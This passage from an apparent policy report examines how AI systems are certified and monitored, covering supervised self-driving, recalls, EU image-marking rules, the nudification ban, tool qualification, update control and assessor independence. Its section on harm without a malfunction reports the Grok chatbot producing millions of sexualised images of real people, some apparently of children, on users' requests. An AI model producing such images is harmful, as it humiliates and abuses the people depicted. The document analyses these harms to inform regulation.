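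The allowance depends on the driver staying attentive. If the driver in the example catches only 90 mistakes out of 100, failures become ten times as frequent, although the car hasn't changed. Better software can make drivers less attentive, because someone who has watched the car drive perfectly for a month has little reason to stay alert, unlike someone who has to step in every few minutes.

In its briefing *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe*, the European Transport Safety Council warns that drivers who supervise an automated system become over-confident, pay less attention and react more slowly in emergencies. The Council has repeatedly objected to rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel while leaving them responsible for the outcome. It also asks why regulators are expanding such systems just as they finish rules for cars that relieve the driver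 of that responsibility.

Evidence supports the warning. In a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, volunteers drove a Volvo with lane centring for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The trial was small, and the car had no camera watching the driver's eyes. The Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona had a paid safety driver on board whose only task was to supervise it. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

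RDW relies on monitoring to prevent this. Sensors in the Tesla check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel, though drivers need not hold it. The car warns an inattentive driver and, if the inattention continues, temporarily disables the system. This monitoring should catch a driver who is reading a newspaper, but it is less likely to catch one who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. A trial that measured how fast supervising drivers respond to a sudden mistake by the system, after months of use with the monitoring on, would be better evidence of whether monitoring works than another million kilometres of ordinary driving.

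Level 3 cars have the same difficulty when they hand control back to the driver. GlobalAutoRegs lists changes to Regulation No. 185 that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the Safety Council proposed in the autumn. The car would have to switch off any film it is showing when the handover begins, and keep safe control until the handover is complete. It could give up control only once the driver was in a position to use the controls and had responded appropriately. These precautions are sensible because distracted drivers are slow to refocus on the road.

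### Self-certification in the United States

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no authority there would have to approve the driverless taxi or FSD Supervised before sale. The federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but none sets a required level of skill for the driving software. A company can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car without claiming anything about how well it recognises pedestrians. Some states, including California, do require permits for driverless services.

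| | UN Regulation No. 185 | UN Regulation No. 171 with an EU exemption | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A driverless taxi in Europe | FSD Supervised in the Netherlands | A driverless taxi in Arizona |
| Who decides before sale | A type approval authority | A type approval authority, then an EU vote for wider use | The manufacturer |
| What the manufacturer must show about the driving | It is at least as good as a competent and careful person's | With the driver supervising, it is at least as safe as existing rules ensure | Nothing under the federal standards |
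| Main check after sale | Monitoring and reports to the authority | Reports to the authority, monthly for Tesla | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

Federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and press for a recall, which for software usually means an over-the-air update. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, as it was being towed at an odd angle. The software, which ran on every car in the fleet, had wrongly predicted which way the pickup would move. Waymo updated its cars within weeks and in February 2024 filed a recall covering 444 of them.

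Nobody was hurt, and the recall worked as intended. But the case also shows the weakness of relying on recalls. The second car made the same mistake as the first before anyone could have corrected it, and if the cars had hit pedestrians instead of the pickup, both collisions might have been fatal.

A recall can also fail to fix the problem. In the same month, Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA considered Autopilot's driver monitoring too weak to prevent misuse. Tesla added warnings through an update. Four months later, after more crashes in updated cars, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate.

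An advantage of the American system is that driverless cars reached the public earlier. By July 2025, Waymo's had covered more than 100 million miles without a human driver, which provided more evidence on injuries than any test before sale could have. But passengers and pedestrians bore the risk while the company collected that evidence.

American law makes it hard to copy the UN approach. Federal standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a safety case cannot meet that condition because it is a document. The Alliance would accept a separate regulation under which NHTSA audits the documents, but it opposes review before sale and says the agency lacks both the legal power and the staff to do it. It also claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft expects.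 The Alliance represents companies that would face the delay, but its concern about capacity should be taken seriously, because RDW needed 18 months for a system with a driver.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation is also concerned about lawsuits. In the United States, people who sue a company can demand its internal documents, and an honest safety case lists doubts about the product. The Alliance wants to stop courts from treating such analyses as admissions of fault. Without some protection, engineers may avoid writing their doubts down, which would defeat the purpose of a safety case. Complete protection, however, would make it harder for a victim to prove that the company knew of the danger.

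Recent federal steps have been modest. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs, including automated vehicles. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) sought to extend its crash reporting rules for three years and streamline their requirements. On 31 July it began collecting comments on new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and driverless operation. The comment period runs for a year, and the guidance will be voluntary, according to its presentation on GlobalAutoRegs.

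Some companies have meanwhile hired auditors voluntarily. Waymo announced in November 2025 that outsiders had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance, in which staff advise the driving software in ambiguous situations. Such audits cover matters that the federal standards do not. An audit of the programme mainly examines how the company builds and maintains its safety argument, much like the audit of a management system under UN Regulation No. 185. But that regulation also requires the authority to judge whether the argument is convincing for a particular vehicle, and the authority can refuse to allow the vehicle on the road. Waymo's auditors had no such power, and Waymo decided what they would examine and how much of their findings to publish.

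## Requirements for creative image tools

An image generator's ordinary errors, such as a six-fingered hand or a coat that is blue instead of red, don't injure anyone, so neither the EU nor the United States requires a safety certificate before release. A publisher that wants at most one flawed picture in 100 can put that limit in its contract and check it by testing 299 pictures.

The EU's AI Act still imposes a marking duty, and developers of large models also have to disclose where their training data came from.

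### Marking synthetic pictures

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop a generative system and put it on the market, to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted to give them six months and the European Parliament three, and the negotiators settled on four.

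According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Adding a person to a holiday photo would presumably require a mark, but correcting its brightness would not. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. A robust mark survives changes to the picture, and an interoperable one works with other companies' software. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, points out that no technique yet meets all four criteria (IPTC, 2026).

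The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for two marks on every picture, except in a few closed products that cannot export their output. One is metadata, a record in the image file that AI made or altered the picture, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. The other is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels. Metadata can hold more information, but many websites discard it when they compress an uploaded picture, while a watermark usually survives compression.

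Companies that sign the code also promise to keep existing marks when a user uploads a marked picture for editing, and to give the public a free way to detect their marks. Fact-checkers currently have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of showing which detector to use.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, signatories can use it to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the providers.

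No outside assessor has to test the marks before release. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a signatory may rely on its own documented tests, which an authority can review later.

### How well the marks survive

Watermarks seem to survive ordinary editing well but often fail against deliberate attempts to remove them. In 2023, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria tested a watermark built into an image generator. After they cropped away 90% of each picture, the detector still recognised more than 90% of the pictures, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. In the same year, a team led by Xuandong Zhao at the University of California, Santa Barbara, removed a particularly resilient invisible watermark from 93 to 99% of the pictures that carried it, whereas simpler attempts had removed it from at most 3%. Newer watermarks may do better.

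Even a tiny false alarm rate matters for a large platform. If it checked a billion genuine photographs a day and wrongly labeled one in a million as synthetic, it would mislabel 1,000 a day.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures of a flood are synthetic, and a detector finds marks on 180 of them. The remaining 820 pictures include 20 synthetic ones, or about 2%. If half of the synthetic pictures come from tools that add no mark, a detector with the same 90% success rate on marked pictures finds only 90, and 110 of the remaining 910 pictures, or about 12%, are synthetic.

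The Act also requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, to tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. IPTC notes that the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The requirement therefore covers an advertising agency that publishes a deepfake of a footballer, but not a teenager who posts one of a classmate.

### Training data and copyright

Large image generators also fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a text-to-image model usually counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The provider must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices from copyright holders who don't want their works mined for data. Both duties cover open-source models too. They have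 applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

In the Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main data sets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A photographer can therefore often learn whether the developer collected pictures from the website that hosts her work, but not whether it used a particular photograph.

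The summary is much less detailed than the data record that the Act requires for high-risk systems. For example, a list of domains would be of little help in determining whether a generator can produce abusive pictures, because that depends partly on which images the developer removed before training.

### Harm without a malfunction

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it often produced the pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of these sexualised pictures appeared to show children.

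The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it did not determine how many pictures were made by altering a real person's photograph without consent. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so it could be wrong by a fifth through chance. But even if only one in 100 of the 3 million pictures were abusive images of a real person, a single tool would still have produced 30,000 of them in 11 days.

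Politicians are frequent targets. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, though most were only "associated with" it. Of the 50, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. For 22 members, a page with their biography or portrait linked directly to a tool for making such pictures. Such a search seldom reveals which tools people used, so it cannot show how much of the material came from mainstream products.

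A watermark on a fake nude photograph does little for the victim, because the photograph can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing such content afterwards, or being transparent about it, is "not nearly enough".

### The EU ban

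According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on sexual deepfakes. The Parliament and the member states' governments both added a ban in March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December. Brussels Signal reports in *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) that the decision came after the global outrage over Grok.

The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material.

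A provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to produce this material. It also may not sell a system for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The outcome has to be possible without significant technical modification. Four invented products show how the test might work:

| Product | May the provider sell it? | Reason |
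|---|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing people in photographs without their consent | No | This is its intended purpose |
| A photo editor with no filters that produces such pictures whenever a user asks | No | The outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and nothing prevents it |
| The same editor with up-to-date filters, monitoring and quick corrections, which one user still manages to abuse | Probably | Safeguards can be adequate without being perfect |
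| A downloadable model that can produce such pictures only after a specialist retrains it | Probably | The retraining may count as significant technical modification |

The ban excludes realistic pictures in which the intimate parts are covered, unless they show sexually explicit activity. It would therefore not have applied to many of the Grok pictures of adults in underwear or swimwear, however humiliating. The ban on using a system applies only to deployers who intend to produce the prohibited material. Private users do not count as deployers, so ordinary criminal law probably remains the main remedy against them.

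*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, stresses that this is not a blanket ban on image generators. It adds that banning the tools does not remove material already in circulation.

### Showing that safeguards are adequate

In the amendment's preamble, the European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards a provider can use: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, and watching for repeated abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited pictures or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but the legislators did not say how much reduction is sufficient.

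Before release, a provider could have a separate team try to make the tool produce prohibited pictures, and record how often it succeeds with and without each filter. Testing for child abuse material needs legal protection, because the testers could otherwise commit a crime. The amendment allows such tests where national law provides a defence. After release, useful evidence would include how many attempts the monitoring detects, how many pictures victims report and how long a reported weakness remains unfixed.

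The harm an image editor causes depends on how many requests it receives as well as on its filters' success rate. Suppose a popular editor receives 10 million requests a day to alter photographs of people, and one in 1,000 is for a prohibited picture. Filters that stop 99.9% of those 10,000 prohibited requests still let ten pictures through every day. An editor with 10,000 requests a day in total, the same proportion of prohibited requests and the same filters would produce one prohibited picture about every 100 days. Both providers could claim to match the state of the art, but the popular editor would harm 1,000 times as many people.

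An assessor would also need to know how many legitimate requests the filters block. A filter that rejected all bare skin would prevent much abuse, but it would also block swimwear catalogues, medical illustrations and life drawing.

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can correct a weakness for all users. The developer of a downloadable model cannot recall the copies, so its evidence of safety has to come mainly from the training data and from tests of the model. The European Parliament and Council want authorities to consider the method of release when judging whether corrections are reasonable. That is realistic, but it could lead authorities to expect less from developers of downloadable models, whose mistakes are the hardest to undo.

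No authority or notified body certifies the safeguards in advance. The provider decides whether they are adequate and learns whether an authority agrees only if it investigates. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for missing marks. Providers already have to comply, although the Commission's guidelines are still a draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

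Image generators built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, get somewhat more scrutiny. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to assess and reduce their risks and to pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Parliament and Council treat these duties as the starting point for assessing an AI system built into the platform. An independent auditor therefore examines the safeguards, but the audit covers the whole platform and usually comes after the tool's release.

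On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban. Proving what these sites are for should be easy, but reaching their operators is harder. Shultz and colleagues observe that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. The Commission has started with the companies that lead users to the apps, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they do to stop the apps from spreading. A certificate would make no difference to an operator who ignores the law. It could be more useful for mainstream tools, whose providers want to stay on the market and whose safeguards are open to dispute.

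### When the pictures train a car

The same generator can become safety-critical without anyone misusing it. Suppose a company's pedestrian detector was trained without any night scenes, so the company adds 20,000 pictures from an ordinary image generator. Six-fingered hands do no harm, since a car's camera can hardly make out fingers at 40 metres. But if the generator almost always shows people at night in pale clothes under a street lamp, the detector may never learn to detect someone in a dark coat, even though every picture looks perfect.

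ISO 26262 deals with such problems through tool qualification, a procedure for software that engineers use to develop a car. They first ask whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide one. If so, they estimate how likely they are to notice it. The answers give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that developers would prevent or detect it | Level |
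|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the recommended qualification methods depend on the product's ASIL. For a TCL3 tool and an ASIL A function, engineers can rely on a good record of earlier use or an evaluation of the maker's development process. For automatic braking at ASIL D, the standard more strongly recommends testing the tool for its intended use or choosing one whose maker followed a safety standard.

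The generator's level depends mainly on how the company tests its detector. If the company uses thousands of real photographs taken at night on other streets, it will probably find that the detector misses people in dark coats, and it can argue for TCL1. If it also makes the test pictures with the generator, they will contain the same pale clothes. The detector could then score 99% and still miss most people in dark coats, which would put the generator at TCL3.

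Looking through the pictures is a weaker check. Suppose the generator adds an unrequested pedestrian to the background of 3% of the pictures, and these pedestrians go unlabeled. The detector then has 600 examples that train it to ignore a pedestrian. Someone who carefully examines 100 random pictures has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. But they could find the shortage of dark coats only by counting coats across the pictures and comparing the result with real streets.

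The marking duty could interfere with the detector's training. If all the night pictures with pedestrians are synthetic and all those of empty streets are real, only the pictures with people contain the invisible watermark, and the detector might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the people. The company can reduce this risk by also generating pictures of empty streets, and a test on real photographs would reveal the error.

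Like a pedestrian detector, a general image generator has no complete specification, so qualifying it for ASIL D would be very hard. The company developing the car's software would do better to strengthen its tests on real photographs. Either way, that company has to do the work, and the generator's developer may never learn that its product contributed to a braking system.

### Light rules or graded ones

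There is a good case for not regulating most image tools. Pictures are a form of expression, and a government that had to approve every generator could use that power to influence what pictures people make. Small developers may not be able to afford assessments, and most errors waste a few seconds of the user's time. The European Parliament and Council considered the concern about expression, and they defend the ban as proportionate partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards in tools with other purposes.

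The argument that errors are easy to reverse holds only when the person who sees the picture is the one it could harm. A woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude picture of her cannot simply discard it. Shultz and colleagues criticize the EU's rules for relying on victims to find and report such pictures and setting no fixed deadline for removing them. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours, though people can make many copies in that time.

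Requirements could instead depend on foreseeable misuse and the number of people a tool reaches. A program that draws only cartoon animals would need only the marks, while one that lets millions of users edit photographs of strangers would also need an independent test of its safeguards before release. If the test cost €200,000, that would be a fifth of a cent per user for a tool with 100 million users, but €200 each for a tool with 1,000. A size threshold would miss small apps built for abuse, but the ban already covers them because of their intended purpose.

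An independent test would delay new features and might miss some kinds of misuse, but the delay seems worth accepting for widely used tools that edit pictures of real people. X restricted Grok's editing of such pictures in mid-January 2026, after users had already made an enormous number of edits. Because these edits required no technical skill, a few days of testing would very probably have revealed the problem before the feature was released.

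## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

A certificate covers only the version the assessor examined, used in the conditions the developer stated. But carmakers can send new software to a whole fleet almost as quickly as X could restrict Grok's image editing. Once the developer retrains the model, the test reports no longer describe the version on the road.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. Many American hospitals use a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Covid-19 patients arrived in spring 2020, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the program's daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the program off that April. Such changes are easy to overlook. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing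 Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model's accuracy can fall while the usual technical measures, such as processor and memory use, look normal.

### Telling the assessor

Under point 4.7 of Annex VII to the EU AI Act, a developer must inform its notified body of any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The developer must also report any such change it discovers afterwards, for example because a supplier has replaced a component. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It must still assess the change before issuing a supplement, and it can refuse to issue one.

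The developer must also report changes to its quality system. For example, if a company starts using an AI model instead of people to label its images, no product has changed yet, but every later update will depend on the new labels, so the notified body may decide to reassess the quality system. The notified body also audits the developer periodically, and as part of these audits it can visit the developer's premises and run further tests on certified products. Annex VII sets no frequency for these audits.

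The weak point is that the developer first decides whether a change could affect compliance. An engineer who compresses camera images to save memory may see no reason to tell anyone, even if the compression blurs distant pedestrians. The notified body might then not find out until the next audit.

Point 4.7 directly covers systems certified under the Act's own procedure, which are mainly biometric. Cars, lifts and medical devices follow the change rules in their own laws. For vehicles, the authority similarly decides whether to extend an approval or require a new one.

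### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI seek approval for some future changes before the first sale by including a "predetermined change control plan" in their original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out those changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan contains the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*.

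Suppose a program detects strokes in images from two makes of scanner, and the company wants to add a third. Its plan could require 500 new scans, retraining, and a test in which the program finds at least 95% of strokes in images from each make. The assessment of effects would cover the risk of the program getting worse on the two older makes. If the new version passes, the company can release it. A version that looks for brain tumours would fall outside the plan because it has a different purpose.

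A badly written plan could let quality decline gradually. If it allows the share of strokes detected to fall by one percentage point with each update, ten updates could lower that share from 95% to 85%. The company should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA reviewed.

The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not trigger a new one.

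### Testing a claim on the road

Locherer and colleagues distinguish safety performance indicators, which test whether a claim in the safety case still holds, from ordinary performance measures, such as the share of people a detector finds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) likewise recommends attaching indicators to individual claims so that engineers can check the assumptions behind each claim.

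The safety case for the hypothetical daylight-only braking system might claim that the detector misses a pedestrian in five successive images in at most one encounter in 10,000. At 30 images a second, five images take a sixth of a second, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 2.2 metres in that time. Such a lapse seldom causes a crash by itself, so the indicator can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

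If 1,000 cars each meet 100 pedestrians a day, the fleet has 100,000 encounters a day and the claim allows ten lapses a day. All summer the fleet records about six a day, but in September the number jumps to 40. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the jump, because even if the true rate were exactly at the limit, the fleet would record 20 or more lapses on only about one day in 290.

The engineers find from the recordings that most of the new lapses involve children wearing hooded rain ponchos that a local school has handed out. The ponchos appear in only 200 of the 100,000 daily encounters. If those encounters contain about as many images as the others, missing every child in a poncho would lower the detector's average score by at most 0.2 percentage points, a drop that someone watching only the average could easily overlook.

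Indicators work less well for small fleets. Ten cars with the same problem would record about two lapses every five days, and their engineers would need two or three weeks to be confident that the rate had risen. The count is also too low if nothing else on the car detects the child.

Other indicators measure how close a car comes to a crash. The European Commission tested some on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored highest, at 0.883, which means a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, the number of seconds before impact at current speeds, scored 0.832.

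These scores are accurate enough to show a trend across a fleet but not to judge a single trip. Suppose one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, and a threshold flags 80% of the trips that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't. It would flag roughly 2,000 of every 10,000 trips, and at most one or so of those would end in a crash.

### One update and the decision about it

The developer adds 5,000 images of people in ponchos and retrains the detector. Retraining can alter every parameter, so the new version may be worse at something else, such as recognising people under umbrellas. The developer can run the new version on recordings of the 30,000 original test encounters within a day, but also needs new encounters, because engineers who keep reusing a test end up adjusting the model to it.

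Suppose the new version recognises children in ponchos as reliably as other people and does at least as well as the old one on everyone else. If point 4.7 applied to this system, the developer would have to report the update, since retraining could affect compliance. A supplement would probably be enough. The notified body would need to examine the new images and test results, but the evidence about the brakes and the light sensor would still be valid. Other changes would lead to different decisions:

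| Change | Probable decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New colours in the settings menu | No assessment | It cannot affect compliance or the intended purpose |
| Retraining with the poncho images | Supplement to the certificate | The detector changes, but its purpose and conditions of use do not |
| Use after dark | New assessment | The system's purpose changes, and none of the tests cover it |
| One AI model in place of the separate detector and controller | New assessment | The safety case no longer describes the system |

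Regulators have not yet decided where to draw these lines for driverless cars. The UN working group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October the Netherlands proposed auditing how a manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and changes, partly so that model updates would not need re-approval (GlobalAutoRegs lists the presentation). That would suit companies that retrain every few weeks. But a company with a sound process can still produce a bad model, so the authority should at least see test results for each version.

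### Reports after sale

Manufacturers must also monitor their cars under UN Regulation No. 185. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes the draft global text as requiring both periodic reports and reports of individual "occurrences", whose criteria include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance objects that the injury criterion could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a trivial bump can immobilise a car by breaking a sensor. Those are fair reasons to give such events low priority, but a bump that breaks a sensor is still a collision and worth reporting.

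Under guidance that the European Commission and its research centre proposed in May, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not have to correct something each time (GlobalAutoRegs). Not requiring a correction is sensible when, for example, another driver has run a red light, but it leaves a lot to the manufacturer's judgement. In October the Commission suggested amendments that would explicitly link findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval, and would require an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain called the definition of a "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent the same month (GlobalAutoRegs).

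In the United States, companies must report the most severe crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA within five days and less severe ones monthly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using these reports to compare systems, because a fleet that drives more has more opportunities to crash. The same applies to two versions of one system. Suppose a fleet has 12 crashes over 10 million miles in the month before an update, and 15 crashes over 15 million miles in the month after. The number of crashes rose, but the crash rate fell from 1.2 to 1 per million miles.

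The value of reports also depends on the company's honesty. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about its October 2023 accident in San Francisco left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars two weeks later.

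### What recalls reveal

Research offers little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor, document and control AI systems in use, and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic operation. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies qualified, so another team might have chosen different ones.

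Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) checked the FDA's recall records for the 950 AI-enabled medical devices it had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or about 6% of the devices. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed defects that the review before sale had missed. Devices that were never recalled may also have defects, since a program that overlooks an occasional stroke may never draw a complaint.

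An update can create a defect. In October 2021 Tesla sent new software to drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving system. A communication fault between two chips made some cars brake for no reason. Tesla began sending a corrected version the next day and recalled 11,704 cars. It knew of no crashes caused by the fault.

An update meant to fix a problem can also fail to fix it. By late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times since the start of the school year that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Five were in November, after Waymo had updated the software to solve the problem. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. Neither case shows how often updates go wrong, but an assessor who compared the old and new versions in a few hundred simulated encounters with school buses might well have noticed that the fix was incomplete.

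### Does review delay safety fixes?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that long reviews would delay technology that improves safety, and that extensive paperwork can freeze a design that engineers want to keep improving. It also wants small changes to a car's operating conditions to be allowed without full recertification.

The objection is strong for urgent fixes. Suppose a defect injures one person a week and a review takes four weeks. About four people will be injured during the review. If an unreviewed fix has a 5% chance of introducing a new defect that injures ten people before anyone corrects it, releasing it immediately causes an average of 0.5 injuries. But if an update with the same risk only adds a feature, waiting for review prevents those 0.5 injuries and merely inconveniences users. The 5% would usually be the company's own estimate, and the company has a reason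 to make it low.

Companies can often reduce the danger before a new version is ready. A driverless taxi that fails to recognise children in ponchos could stay away from the school until then. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Such a restriction needs little review because the car does nothing new.

Releasing an update to a few cars first also helps, but only against frequent errors. If 30 cars try it for a week and each drives 100 miles a day, they cover 21,000 miles. That is almost certainly enough to reveal a fault that occurs once every 5,000 miles, like unnecessary braking, but there is only about a 2% chance of finding one that occurs once in a million miles. The rarer fault could still kill people when a large fleet runs the update.

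An authority could let companies release urgent fixes immediately if they submit the test results within days and can restore the old version. It would also have to check afterwards whether each fix had been urgent, because otherwise companies would start describing routine updates as urgent.

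## Who may assess

Whoever judges whether an update was urgent must understand the system and gain nothing from the answer. Safety standards therefore specify how independent the assessor must be from the people who built the product, and they require more independence at higher integrity levels.

### Degrees of independence

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines three degrees of independence for assessors. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work but may share an office with the people who do it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has its own management and resources.

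ISO 26262, the car industry's version, has four degrees of independence. At I0 the standard only recommends a check, and at I1 it requires one. In both cases, anyone except the person who did the work may do the check. At I2 the assessor must come from outside the team and have a different direct superior. At I3 the assessor must be independent of the whole department in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

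| Integrity level | Who may carry out the overall safety assessment |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or a department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |
| ASIL A | No assessment required |
| ASIL B | Anyone but the author, if the company follows the recommendation to have an assessment (I0) |
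| ASIL C | Someone from outside the team (I2) |
| ASIL D | Someone from outside the department (I3) |

The loss of both rear lights, an ASIL A hazard, requires no overall assessment. Automatic braking in a driverless car is ASIL D and needs an assessor with I3 independence. For an emergency shutdown valve at SIL 3, an assessor from another department of the same company can be enough. If a neural network decides when to close the valve, the technology is new and the company probably has little experience with it, so an independent organisation would be more appropriate.

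An "independent organisation" can belong to the same company as the developers. IEC 61508 lets a large firm use an internal unit if the unit's management and resources are separate from the developers'. The assessor at I3 can also be a company employee.

The ASIL determines who assesses the product, so a carmaker that rates a hazard B instead of C also makes the assessment optional. ISO 26262 guards against this by requiring an I3 review of the hazard analysis, whatever the resulting ASIL.

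### Who checks the assessors

An independent assessor can still be incompetent. In Europe, the main safeguard for outside assessors is accreditation. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, calls it "the last level of public control". Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which is non-profit and acts with public authority. Germany's is DAkkS, where Jacobs and colleagues work. DAkkS examines an assessor's staff, methods and impartiality.

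Accreditation bodies must themselves follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. They also evaluate one another through an association called European co-operation for Accreditation, so experts from other countries periodically review DAkkS's work.

Even an accredited firm becomes a notified body only after a public notifying authority in its country designates it and informs the European Commission and the other EU states. Under the AI Act, the Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it has proved its competence in another way. The notifying authority may not sell assessments or consultancy.

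Each body in this chain mainly examines the one below it, and none repeats the product tests. If the accreditation body's experts don't know that near-identical images can end up in both the training and test data, they won't notice when an assessor fails to check for them.

### Certified companies and certified products

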